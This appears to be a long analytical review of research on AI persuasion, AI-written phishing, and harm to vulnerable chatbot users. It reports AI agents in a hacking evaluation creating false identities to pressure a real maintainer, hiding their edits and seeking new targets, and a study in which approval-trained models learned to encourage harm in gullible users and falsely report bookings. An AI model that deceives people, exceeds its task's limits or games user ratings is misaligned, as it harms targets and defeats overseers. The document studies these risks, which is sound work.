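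Testing personalisation on its own requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts, which none of those comparisons does. The 2025 article reported that this difference was significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected the p-value to 0.07 in *Author Correction*, citing a calculation error. The odds were 49% higher with the facts, but the confidence interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher. With only 150 debates in each group, the data are compatible with no benefit and with a doubling of the odds. Salvi and colleagues now accept that this comparison doesn't establish that personalisation helped GPT-4. They still conclude that GPT-4 uses personal information more effectively than people do, but the correction doesn't report the test this claim needs, which is whether the facts helped GPT-4 more than they helped humans.

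Earlier work was also divided. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) reports that political advertisements matched to people's personalities worked better than unmatched ones. According to a review by Xi, Zeng and colleagues, *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (2026), Matz and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written messages can be more influential when they fit the recipient's profile. But when Hackenburg and the political scientist Helen Margetts had a model write political messages tailored to people's age, education and politics, these did no better than untargeted messages. The targeted messages moved people by 4.8 points and the untargeted ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts stress that they do not conclude that personalisation can't work, and that other models or methods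 may well do better.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran the experiments behind news reports that customised messages work no better than one basic argument. GPT-4 argued against the views of 3,681 Americans on immigration or on schools. It used one of four approaches:

1. a single generic message
2. a single message fitted to the participant's survey answers
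3. a six-turn debate
4. a six-turn motivational interview, a technique from therapy in which questions lead the person to talk herself into a change

The researchers had predicted that the generic message would do worst and the interview best. But all four moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and none was clearly better than the generic message. The interview was often the least effective, according to Petrova's (2026) news report on the study, *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*.

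The experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, so they would have missed a gain of 0.43, and their result is consistent with the UK study's. Argyle and colleagues also checked the texts and found that GPT-4 had used similar arguments in all four approaches, mostly changing how it presented them. Keeping the arguments similar was good practice for isolating the effect of customisation, but it meant the experiments did not test using a profile to choose the argument, which is what a persuader would most want one for.

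### Two experiments from 2026

Xi and colleagues had 813 people in China talk about genetically modified food with a chatbot built on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. They gave the chatbot either no information about the participant beforehand, the participant's demographic details, the participant's view of how risky such food is, or both kinds of information. Across all four groups, attitudes rose from 3.8 to 4.6 on a 7-point scale. Neither kind of information alone produced a significant gain. Together they added 0.19 points (p = 0.03), but one result at that level among three versions tested is fairly weak evidence.

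The gain from combining the two was significant among people who saw less risk in the food (0.26 points) but not among the larger group who saw more (0.16 points). Xi and colleagues suggest that the second group's resistance has deeper political roots. But the two gains differ by about 0.11, with a standard error of about 0.15, so the study doesn't show that personalisation worked better on one group than on the other.

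*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that adapted to participants' heart rate and pupil size. Through a virtual-reality headset, 24 people each had four conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot, which argued against opinions they had chosen. The headset took the measurements and, in two of the conversations, passed them to the model. Participants did not know this until halfway through.

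Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Over all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot when it had the signals. They moved at least one point towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

These are large differences, but the signals may not have caused them. When the model received the signals, it also received instructions to infer the participant's state and choose a suitable tone, which it otherwise lacked. It also asked fewer questions with the signals, with a question mark in 68% of its replies instead of 92%. Asserting more and asking less might make a chatbot more persuasive even without the signals. Giving the model the same instructions with somebody else's signals would be one way to test this.

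### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | What the system knew | Gain from knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | 42,357 | first rating and reasons, sometimes nine other items | 0.43 pp (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Argyle and colleagues | 3,681 | survey answers | none found; 2 pp would have been detectable |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | 900 | six demographic facts | odds 49% higher (3% lower to 128% higher) |
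| Xi and colleagues | 813 | demographics and views on risk | 3 pp (0.3 to 6) |
| Wei and colleagues | 24 | heart rate and pupil size | 10 pp (1 to 18) |

(The last two rows convert the 7-point scales to percentages of the scale's full range.)

The smaller studies found larger gains. Small studies tend to exaggerate gains, which probably accounts for much of the disagreement. The interval for the food study also includes 0.43. But the smallest study used the most intimate information too, so the table can't show how much each factor contributes.

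Demographic profiles contain little information about a particular person. The University of Oxford (2024) illustrates demographic targeting by contrasting a 28-year-old liberal, non-religious graduate with a 61-year-old religious conservative who finished only high school. Many people fit each description, and they disagree about which arguments are convincing.

The strength of the generic message matters too. In the debates, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so knowing which point to make might have helped, whereas the models in the UK study could make them all. How the persuader chooses the message may also matter. Most of these studies relied on the model's guess about what would suit the participant. In a 2023 study, Tappin and colleagues first tested political messages on a large sample, then used machine learning to pick the best one for each kind of person.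 On a single issue, this made the messages about 70% more persuasive, though for a typical written message that gain is still only a few points.

Finally, the studies measured different things. After Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensors, the signals' advantage in rated persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but there was no clear evidence that their advantage in changing opinions shrank. Having people rate how persuasive a message was may therefore give a different result from measuring whether it changed their opinions.

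### Whether targeting adds little

There is good evidence that giving a model a profile of the person adds little to its influence on policy opinions. The largest study gave models people's own reasons for their views and tried several methods of personalization, but the gain was less than a point. The models it tested date from May 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may make better use of a profile, but nobody has shown that they do.

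It is much less clear that this applies to the finance officer. In every one of these experiments, the persuader could make its case without knowing anything about the participant, because an argument about tax can be put to any reader. The fraudster can't write his letter without knowing the supplier's name, the open invoice and the officer's role, so the 5% that a profile adds to a political argument doesn't indicate how much this information helps him.

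The same goes for a person's debts, loyalties and duties, none of which appeared in any profile. A persuader who knows that an official is in debt can offer her money. If he knows whom she trusts, he can pretend to be that person. If he knows her duties, he can ask for something she does every day. Each tactic changes what she stands to gain or what she believes about the request, while the experiments tested only how well a model could argue.

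But no study yet shows that richer knowledge gives large gains. The sensor experiment comes closest, but it can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of instructions. Knowledge can also backfire. An officer who receives a message containing details she never shared may become alarmed and call the supplier, and a wrong guess about her loyalties could expose the attempt.

There is equally little evidence on whether long acquaintance makes influence stronger. Petrova notes that personalisation may work much better over months or years than in a single short exchange. Kalla's eight-week experiment did not test whether knowing people better helped the chatbot persuade them. The adviser in Jones and colleagues' study earned trust by being right four times in a row, which required no personal information.

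## Deceiving a chosen employee or official

Nearly all the persuasion experiments measured whether people changed their minds. A finance officer can approve a forged invoice without changing her mind. She already believes that her company should pay its suppliers and that this supplier is real, so the fraudster only has to deceive her about who sent the invoice.

Social engineering is a different task from changing opinions, and in most respects an easier one. The fraudster needs only one act from the target, so it doesn't matter what she thinks an hour later, and he can pose as somebody she trusts. But she can check his claims in a way that she can't check whether a tax is fair, for example by calling the supplier to ask whether it sent the invoice.

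Researchers can't defraud people to find out how often deceiving a chosen employee or official works. Phishing means sending deceptive messages to make people open a link or give away a password, and spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person. For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers asked volunteers how suspicious spear-phishing emails looked, because they decided that testing the emails on their intended targets raised serious ethical concerns. Other researchers have counted clicks on harmless links. Real crimes are also on record, but nobody counts the failed attempts, so the records don't give a success rate.

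### Clicks on harmless links

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) ran a widely quoted test, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, by offering a $5 gift card or donation, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They then randomly assigned the participants to four groups and recorded who clicked the link in the email.

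| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam email (control) | 12% |
| One email by human experts, the same for the whole group | 54% |
| Emails by an AI system that had looked up each recipient online | 54% |
| Emails by the same system, with a person allowed to correct them | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so 54% is about 14 people and 12% is three. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% to 71% for the AI system and from 4% to 30% for the control spam. The AI emails clearly did better than the control spam. But the evidence that they performed "on par" with the experts' email is much weaker, since a true difference of 25 points in either direction would fit the data.

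Heiding and colleagues think the real rates may be higher, because only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity that week. That is plausible, but dividing the clicks by 60 wouldn't correct for inactivity, because the researchers counted anyone who clicked as active. The participants had also signed up to receive emails from strangers, which is a reason to think the real rates are lower.

The experts sent everybody in their group the same email, and it did as well as emails based on individual research. So the study gives no evidence that researching each person helped, and profiles also added little in the opinion experiments. One email could suit 25 students and academics, but Heiding and colleagues doubt that it would suit a more varied group. The AI system's advantage was that it spent only about four cents on each recipient, while the researchers needed about 34 minutes to do the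 same work by hand. The models date from 2024, so the click rates are weak evidence of what a current system could do.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (*Engineered Persuasion*, 2026) looked more closely at what personal details add. They asked 180 American workers for their employer, job title and duties, the name of a coworker and a project the two shared. The AI model GPT-4o then wrote each worker eight phishing emails with varying amounts of this information. The workers, who knew the emails were fake, rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

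| What the model knew | Convincing (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the fullest profile clearly raised the share of people who said they would open the link. The gain of 11 percentage points is far larger than the 0.43 points a profile added in the large UK study of political persuasion, but the two figures measure very different things. People who say they would open a link in an email they know to be fake might not open it at work.

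Personal details also made workers less likely to report the emails they rejected. Among the answers that rejected the link, the share choosing to report the email fell from 37% to 28% as the profile grew, while the share choosing to delete it, which warns nobody else, rose from 14% to 20%. But personal details could also backfire. When workers explained what made an email convincing or not, a third of their comments about these details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or too vague.

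*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails, and each received one to three. Twelve of the 268 emails (4.5%) succeeded, deceiving 11% of the volunteers.

The 12 people whom Heiding and Lermen describe as "compromised" clicked a link and reached a page explaining the study. Each click is an individual effect of +1, as with the forged invoice, because nobody can click a link in an email that never arrived. The study had no emails by human writers and no younger volunteers, so it can't show that AI emails work better than others or that older people are easier to deceive. The researchers suspect that receiving several emails within a few days, in a study about emails, made the volunteers more careful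 than usual.

One of the 12, a retired physician aged 85, told them that he had recently fallen for a real scam but lost no money because his bank declined the transaction.

### A week of conversation

A scammer who befriends somebody can wait, rather than relying on the one chance an email gives. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds affection and trust over weeks or months, then steers the victim to a fraudulent investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) imitated the trust-building stage with volunteers, mostly from one university's community.

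Each volunteer exchanged text messages with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each over seven days. Volunteers believed that both partners were people, but one was an AI agent instructed to deny being an AI. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% of volunteers did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more and sent it well over half of their messages.

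Thirty-two people began the main study and 22 finished, so the AI's 46% success rate represents ten people and the human partners' 18% represents four. The confidence interval for the AI's rate runs from about 27% to 65%. The strength of the evidence that the AI did better than the human partners depends on how many volunteers installed both apps. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if all four people who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, and 18% of the time if none of them did.

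The partners also recommended different apps, the human a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool. No volunteer received the request from a stranger, without the week of conversation. Some people will install a free app for anyone who asks politely, so the experiment can't show how much the friendship contributed.

Even so, the result is worth comparing with Kalla's experiment, in which eight weeks of hidden arguments barely changed people's political views. The AI in the romance study could succeed by being pleasant and then asking for a favour, without having to win an argument.

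Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam operations, many of them trafficking victims forced to work there. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did nothing but find targets and chat with them. They dropped anybody who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts. Once a target trusted them enough, they brought in a senior specialist to take over and ask for money. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using AI in their daily work, mostly to polish, translate and draft messages, but none described an operation that had automated the whole scam.

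These scammers drop people who doubt them, which affects how to interpret any success rate from such an operation. They may be unable to deceive most people, but they don't need to, because they can move on to somebody else. A fraudster who needs one particular officer doesn't have that option.

### Officials and accountants

In June 2025, someone used an AI-generated voice to impersonate US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impersonator left voicemails for at least two of them, according to TRT World's *Rubio impersonator said to have used AI to contact foreign ministers*, which carries a Reuters report on a State Department cable. According to the cable, the impersonator was probably trying to gain access to information or accounts.

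The State Department confirmed the attempt and opened an investigation, but named no suspect. On 3 July it sent the cable to all its diplomatic posts, suggesting that staff warn outside partners about fake accounts. TRT World does not report that anyone gave anything away, so the attempt to deceive the chosen officials is not known to have succeeded.

enikos.gr's news report *Κυβερνητικές πηγές για Ντόκο* describes a video in which Greece's national security secretary, Thanos Dokos, speaks with Russian pranksters posing as Ukrainian officials. Unnamed government sources blamed extremely advanced AI and said that no confidential information had leaked. Both claims suit the government, since it is less embarrassing to be fooled by advanced technology than by a good actor, and the report includes no independent confirmation of either.

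*Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses* (Kapko, 2026) reports the case closest to the finance officer's. Three men allegedly used AI imitations of chief executives and lawyers to trick accounting staff into making large transfers. No court has yet tested the accusations. If they are true, employees whose job includes guarding the company's money approved payments they should have refused. But the $129 million total doesn't show how many accountants the men approached, and it could have come from a handful of attempts or from thousands.

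### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive a chosen person without being asked to, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could solve hacking challenges. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

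In the most serious run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A maintainer, one of the volunteers or staff who look after the project, has to approve each change. The agent researched the maintainers and created false identities to press one of them for approval. One account posed as another person endorsing the change, according to an AISI statement quoted on software developer Simon Willison's weblog.

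The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

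AISI had created unusual conditions by switching off the developers' filters against hacking, giving the agents open internet access, and not telling them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI can't say when, if ever, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

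Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five, included at least one such action. That isn't a reliable rate for the model, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort and some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

A single chosen person's refusal does little by itself to show that the model couldn't have succeeded with someone else. The case is better evidence about persistence, because after the refusal the agent looked for another identity, another person and another route.

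### Many attempts on one person, one attempt on many

How much persistence helps depends on why attempts fail. Suppose a system's attempts succeed 2% of the time. Everybody might fall for 2% of attempts, depending on how tired or distracted they are that day, or 2% of people might always fall and everybody else never. One attempt on each person isn't enough to tell which is true, as with the chatbot that moved people in 5% of its conversations.

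If everyone has a 2% chance of falling for each independent attempt, a person resists 20 attempts with a probability of 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so at least one attempt succeeds 33% of the time. If instead 2% of people always fall for an attempt and the rest never do, 20 attempts on a random person have a 2% chance of succeeding, and 2,000 attempts would have the same chance.

Suppose the attacker makes one attempt on each of 100 people and needs only one of them to fall for it. The probability that all 100 resist is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so at least one person falls for it about 87% of the time. This is true in both cases, because a random person has a 2% chance of falling for the first attempt either way.

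| Attack | Everybody falls 2% of the time | 2% of people always fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt on 1 person | 2% | 2% |
| 20 attempts on 1 person | 33% | 2% |
| 1 attempt on each of 100 people | 87% | 87% |
| 20 attempts on each of 100 people | almost 100% | 87% |

Real people presumably lie somewhere between the two cases. Let q be a person's own chance of falling for an attempt, let p be the average of q over the population, and suppose that attempts on the same person are independent. Then n attempts on a randomly chosen person succeed with probability

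1 − E[(1 − q)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When people differ in how likely they are to be deceived, repeated attempts on one random person succeed less often than the average suggests. If half of people never fall for an attempt and the other half fall for 4% of attempts, the average is 2%, but 20 attempts succeed 28% of the time, compared with 33% if everyone had the same 2% chance. One attempt on each of 100 random people still has an 87% chance of deceiving at least one of them.

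The average success rate is the number that matters when an attacker will take anyone, and even a low rate is alarming. A company where any of 5,000 employees can let an intruder into the network should worry about a rate of one in a thousand. If the attacker needs a particular person, the average gives his chance on the first attempt, provided that the person resembles those in the test. The average isn't enough to determine whether further attempts are worth making.

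Approaching many people also gives defenders more chances to detect the attack. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied test emails that a large American university sent to its staff, who reported 5.6% of them as suspicious. If 100 randomly chosen people each report an email with that probability, at least one report is 99.7% likely. A report only helps if somebody acts on it before the first victim does any damage.

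### What repeat clickers show

Companies that test their staff with fake phishing emails have data on the same people over many attempts, and these data can help decide between the two cases. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a company sent eight test emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. The employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails. Suppose first that everybody had the same 5.67% risk each time, and then that 5.67% of people always clicked:

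| | Same risk for everybody | A fixed few always click | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked at least once | 37% | 6% | 32% |
| Clicked at least twice | 7% | 6% | 10% |

The results are much closer to equal risk than to a fixed few who always click. Five times as many people clicked as would have if the same few were responsible for every click, and the most anyone clicked on was six of the eight.

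But people did differ. Fewer clicked at least once, and more clicked repeatedly, than if everyone had been equally likely to click. Part of the difference came from the experiment, because the company added warnings to suspicious emails for two thirds of the employees, and those without warnings clicked about three times as often. Assuming equal risk only within each group, we would expect 35% to click at least once and 8% to click repeatedly, which is even closer to the observed 32% and 10%.

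The observed figures fit a population in which individual click rates average 5.7% with a standard deviation of 5.6 points, assuming the rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for modeling proportions. About 54% of people in that population would click at least one of 20 emails, compared with 69% if everyone had the same risk and 6% if a fixed few did all the clicking. The exact figure is unreliable because it extrapolates from eight emails to 20, but it suggests that repeatedly emailing a random employee would often work.

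The eight emails also differed in difficulty. If every employee were equally likely to click on a given email, this variation would produce slightly more people who click once and fewer who click twice than the table's predicted numbers. Employees therefore differed from each other somewhat more than the comparison implies.

In a randomised experiment at a large American healthcare organisation, Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran ten test phishing campaigns over eight months on more than 19,500 employees. They concluded in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025) that the usual training was of limited value. According to ATD's *Cybersecurity Training Proves Ineffective* (2026), an article from a professional association for staff trainers, 10% of the employees had clicked at least once after the first month and 56% had by the eighth, so the clicks did not all come from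 the same few people.

Equal risk doesn't fit the results either. If 56% of people click at least once in ten emails and everyone runs the same risk, that risk is 7.9% per email, and about 18% of people should click at least twice and 4% at least three times. SC Magazine UK's *Research*, a news report on the experiment, gives the actual shares as more than a quarter and nearly 10%. One employee fell for every test. At a risk of 7.9%, the chance of anyone among 19,500 people doing that is about one in five million. So some employees were very susceptible, though most clicked at least once.

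Some emails were also far more successful than others, with click rates ranging from 1.8% to 30.8%, according to HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers. If all recipients were equally likely to click on a given email, an attacker would need to send one person about 20 of the weakest emails to match the chance of success of one of the strongest. The number of attempts someone can make on the finance officer may therefore matter less than whether one of them happens to suit her.

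Hydari and colleagues followed 19,341 university employees through up to 17 test campaigns. Employees who clicked on one test email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked. The two percentages would be the same if all employees were equally likely to click, and 100% and 0% if the same few always clicked and nobody else did. The 11-point gap is real, but it is closer to what equal risk would produce.

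The raw gap of 11 points may exist because people differ in lasting ways, or because clicking and then seeing the training page changes how they treat the next email. Hydari and colleagues conclude that lasting differences explain most of the gap, and that a click raises the chance of the next one by 1.4 to 7.1 points. The first conclusion holds at the lower end of that range, but at the upper end the click would account for about two thirds of the gap.

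Repeat clicking was more common when consecutive emails used similar cues. This suggests that susceptibility depends partly on the kind of message, so an employee who ignores ten emails of one kind might still click on another kind.

Reporting is a much steadier habit than clicking. Employees who had reported one test email reported the next one 43% of the time, compared with 4% for those who hadn't. An employer can't predict very well whether the finance officer will click, but her record should be a good guide to whether she'll report a suspicious email.

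Clay Posey and Matthew Canham's 2021 paper *Phishing for Long Tails* found that a minority of users account for most clicks on phishing emails and that some users never click. Lasting differences in susceptibility could produce this pattern, but so could chance if everyone were equally likely to click. If each person received eight emails and had a 5.67% chance of clicking on each, 37% of people would account for every click and 63% would never click. To identify a susceptible person, an employer has to see more repeat clicks than chance would produce.

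A small exploratory study summarised by CybSafe, a security company, compared repeat clickers with "protective stewards", who avoid clicking and report suspicious emails. Both groups could name the signs of a malicious email, so this knowledge may not be what separates them. The repeat clickers were more confident in their ability to spot a malicious email and had more rigid habits when checking their email. General confidence in one's own judgment seems to offer no protection here, although in the experiments with an AI adviser, people who were sure of a particular answer were harder to talk out of it.

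All these employees faced easier tests than a determined fraudster would set. The emails in *Phishing in Organizations* imitated mass phishing, and employees knew that such exercises took place. The company had also planned an email imitating a fraudulent request from the chief executive, which is close to the finance officer's situation, but it cancelled that test because the email caused confusion internally.

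A click is also only the first step in a fraud. In the same experiment, 73% of clicks led to a dangerous action, such as entering a password, and a quarter of all employees took such an action at least once. Approving a payment usually involves more checks, so fraudulent approvals are probably rarer and could come from something closer to a fixed few employees.

The test emails also arrived at random times and were not adapted to what the employee had done before. Somebody pursuing the finance officer would write again after a refusal. If she had called the supplier, she would be on her guard and less likely to be deceived the second time. But if she had written back with her reasons for refusing, the second attempt could address them. No experiment has yet measured which effect is larger.

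## Rare severe effects among vulnerable users

An AI system can seriously harm people even when nobody has targeted them, because it has a great many users and some of them are vulnerable when they use it. A user may be grieving, in debt, short of sleep or beginning to lose touch with reality in a psychotic episode. Stanford's policy brief *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* cites a survey in which 49% of people who reported mental health problems had used chatbots for support.

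These users also give a chatbot far more time than survey participants do. A persuader in an experiment usually gets 10 or 15 minutes on a subject the researchers chose. A lonely user can talk about her own life every evening for weeks, and she favors some replies over others by continuing the conversation, coming back later or pressing a thumbs-up button. If the company trains its next model on these reactions, the model will learn to give the replies users like. Those are usually helpful advice, but some users like it when the model agrees with a belief or plan that will hurt them.

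Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe, while chatting with ChatGPT, that she could resurrect her dead brother. One of the chatbot's messages read, "You're not crazy. You're at the edge of something." The article mentions no scammer, only her own hope and the chatbot's replies, which encouraged her.

### Training a model on its users' approval

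Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on approval could make a model harm vulnerable users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and used other AI models to play the users. The training was a loop:

1. The model replied to a large number of simulated users.
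2. An AI model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs.
4. They trained the model to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, then repeated the loop with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

In the first experiments, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could get a good rating from them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one scenario, the model acted as a therapist for users tempted by gambling, drink, theft or violence, and learned to encourage them. When a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked about selling medication from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets, the trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory. In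 another scenario, the model's ticket-booking tool always failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through.

Few real people reward a therapist for bad advice, so Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated therapy users sensible. An AI model wrote a short profile of each user. The gameable users' profiles implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and their ratings rewarded encouragement. The other profiles implied that the users made their own decisions, and their ratings rewarded good advice. The model being trained could read the profile, much as a commercial chatbot can draw on its stored memory of a user.

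Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Suppose, for illustration, that gameable users rate harmful encouragement 9 and good advice 5, while other users rate them 2 and 8. The model then gets the highest ratings by encouraging harmful behaviour only in gameable users.

| How the model replies | Average rating |
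|---|---|
| Good advice for everybody | 7.94 |
| Harmful encouragement for everybody | 2.14 |
| Harmful encouragement for the 2%, good advice for the rest | 8.02 |

Treating the two groups differently gets the highest average rating, but it scores only 0.08 points higher than giving everyone good advice, so a developer watching the average would hardly notice the change. Within a gameable user's conversation, though, the ratings of the two replies differ by 4 points, which is large enough for the model to learn from in training.

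Knowing the person therefore matters more here than it did in the political experiments, because the reply that pleased one group displeased the other.

Williams and colleagues tested whether the model depended on the word "gullible" or a similar cue, using versions in which half of the users were gameable. In one, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for the gameable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to target the red group even faster than before. In another, the two groups' opening messages were identical, and the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. A model can therefore find vulnerable users through any trait that correlates with vulnerability, and when it is unsure who is vulnerable, it also harms some other users.

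Standard safety tests for toxic language and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) did not detect the problem. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original. One would expect this if the harmful behaviour appears only in response to a cue in the conversation that the test questions don't contain.

The harmful behavior was also difficult to fix. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce it, even when they made up three quarters of the data, though the model scored better on safety tests. Removing conversations that another AI model judged harmful worked better when the model acted as a therapist. When it acted as a booking assistant, this filtering led it to stop lying about the booking and instead talk users out of making one.

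No real person took part. The researchers wrote the rules for how gameable users gave ratings and chose the 2% figure. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training over longer ones, of up to ten steps, was too unstable to produce more harm. The experiment shows that training on approval can create this kind of targeting if such users exist, but not how many exist or what happens over weeks of conversation.

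### What researchers have tested since

Most of the later tests examined how finished chatbots reply to vulnerable people, rather than how training on approval shapes the chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a test by Yeung and colleagues in which simulated users expressed increasingly delusional thoughts. The chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, and did so more when users only hinted at them.

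Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that in tests by Mpathic, a company co-founded by a psychologist, models handled explicit suicide risk fairly well but missed subtler signs of eating disorders. Their advice also tended to get worse as conversations went on. Dolan's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (2026) describes a study in *JAMA Psychiatry* that found popular chatbots tended to give inappropriate or unhelpful replies to messages containing signs of psychosis.

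Two independent groups found OpenAI's recent models safer with vulnerable users than earlier ones, according to *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, a Digital Trends article that relays an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report. One of the groups, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or to encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI reports that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

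With a failure rate of 1% per reply, a conversation with 50 replies would contain at least one failure about 39% of the time if failures were independent. They probably cluster in particular conversations, though, so more conversations would have no failures and a few would have many. Williams and colleagues' result is another reason to be cautious about good scores, since simulated users may lack whatever cue triggers the bad behaviour with real users.

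None of these tests trained a model on real people's ratings to see whether it would pick out vulnerable users. But there is some evidence from real use on whether people reward replies that could harm them.

### How often it happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could weaken a user's own judgement by distorting her picture of reality, replacing her moral judgements with the chatbot's, or taking over decisions that ought to reflect her values.

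To protect privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. A larger model then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". It also looked for signs that the user was vulnerable, such as being in an acute crisis, and that the harm had occurred, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

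| What the larger model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | about 1 in 300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted picture of reality | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |

Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one level. On a four-level scale, a rating of "severe" for a conversation that a person would call "moderate" counts as agreement, so the true rate of severe conversations could still be quite different from 0.076%. The first model also missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone through to rating. "Severe" distortion includes cases where the chatbot made up information, as well as those where it confirmed a delusion.

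Signs of actual harm are probably undercounted, because users who regret following the chatbot's advice have little reason to return and say so. The unit of analysis is also the conversation rather than the person, so one user with a delusion might account for dozens of the flagged conversations, while a belief that grew slowly over several chats might not stand out in any of them.

The rate varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Software makes up about 40% of use, which lowers the overall rate.

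In the worst conversations, the chatbot mostly agreed with what users already believed and seldom invented new beliefs for them. In one group of these conversations, users suspected that family members, colleagues or government agencies were watching them. They asked the chatbot for confirmation, got it in words like "CONFIRMED", and built a more elaborate story. Most groups of such conversations escalated in this way. The chatbot could produce large changes without a goal of its own because the user chose the direction.

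Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. This supports the central assumption of Williams and colleagues' experiment, that some people reward replies that may be bad for them. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, an AI model that predicts which reply people would prefer and is used to train chatbots. Although it was trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential for harm.

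This is evidence that the incentive exists, but not that any deployed model has learned to single out vulnerable users. Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. But the people giving feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust chatbots more, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

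### OpenAI's weekly figures

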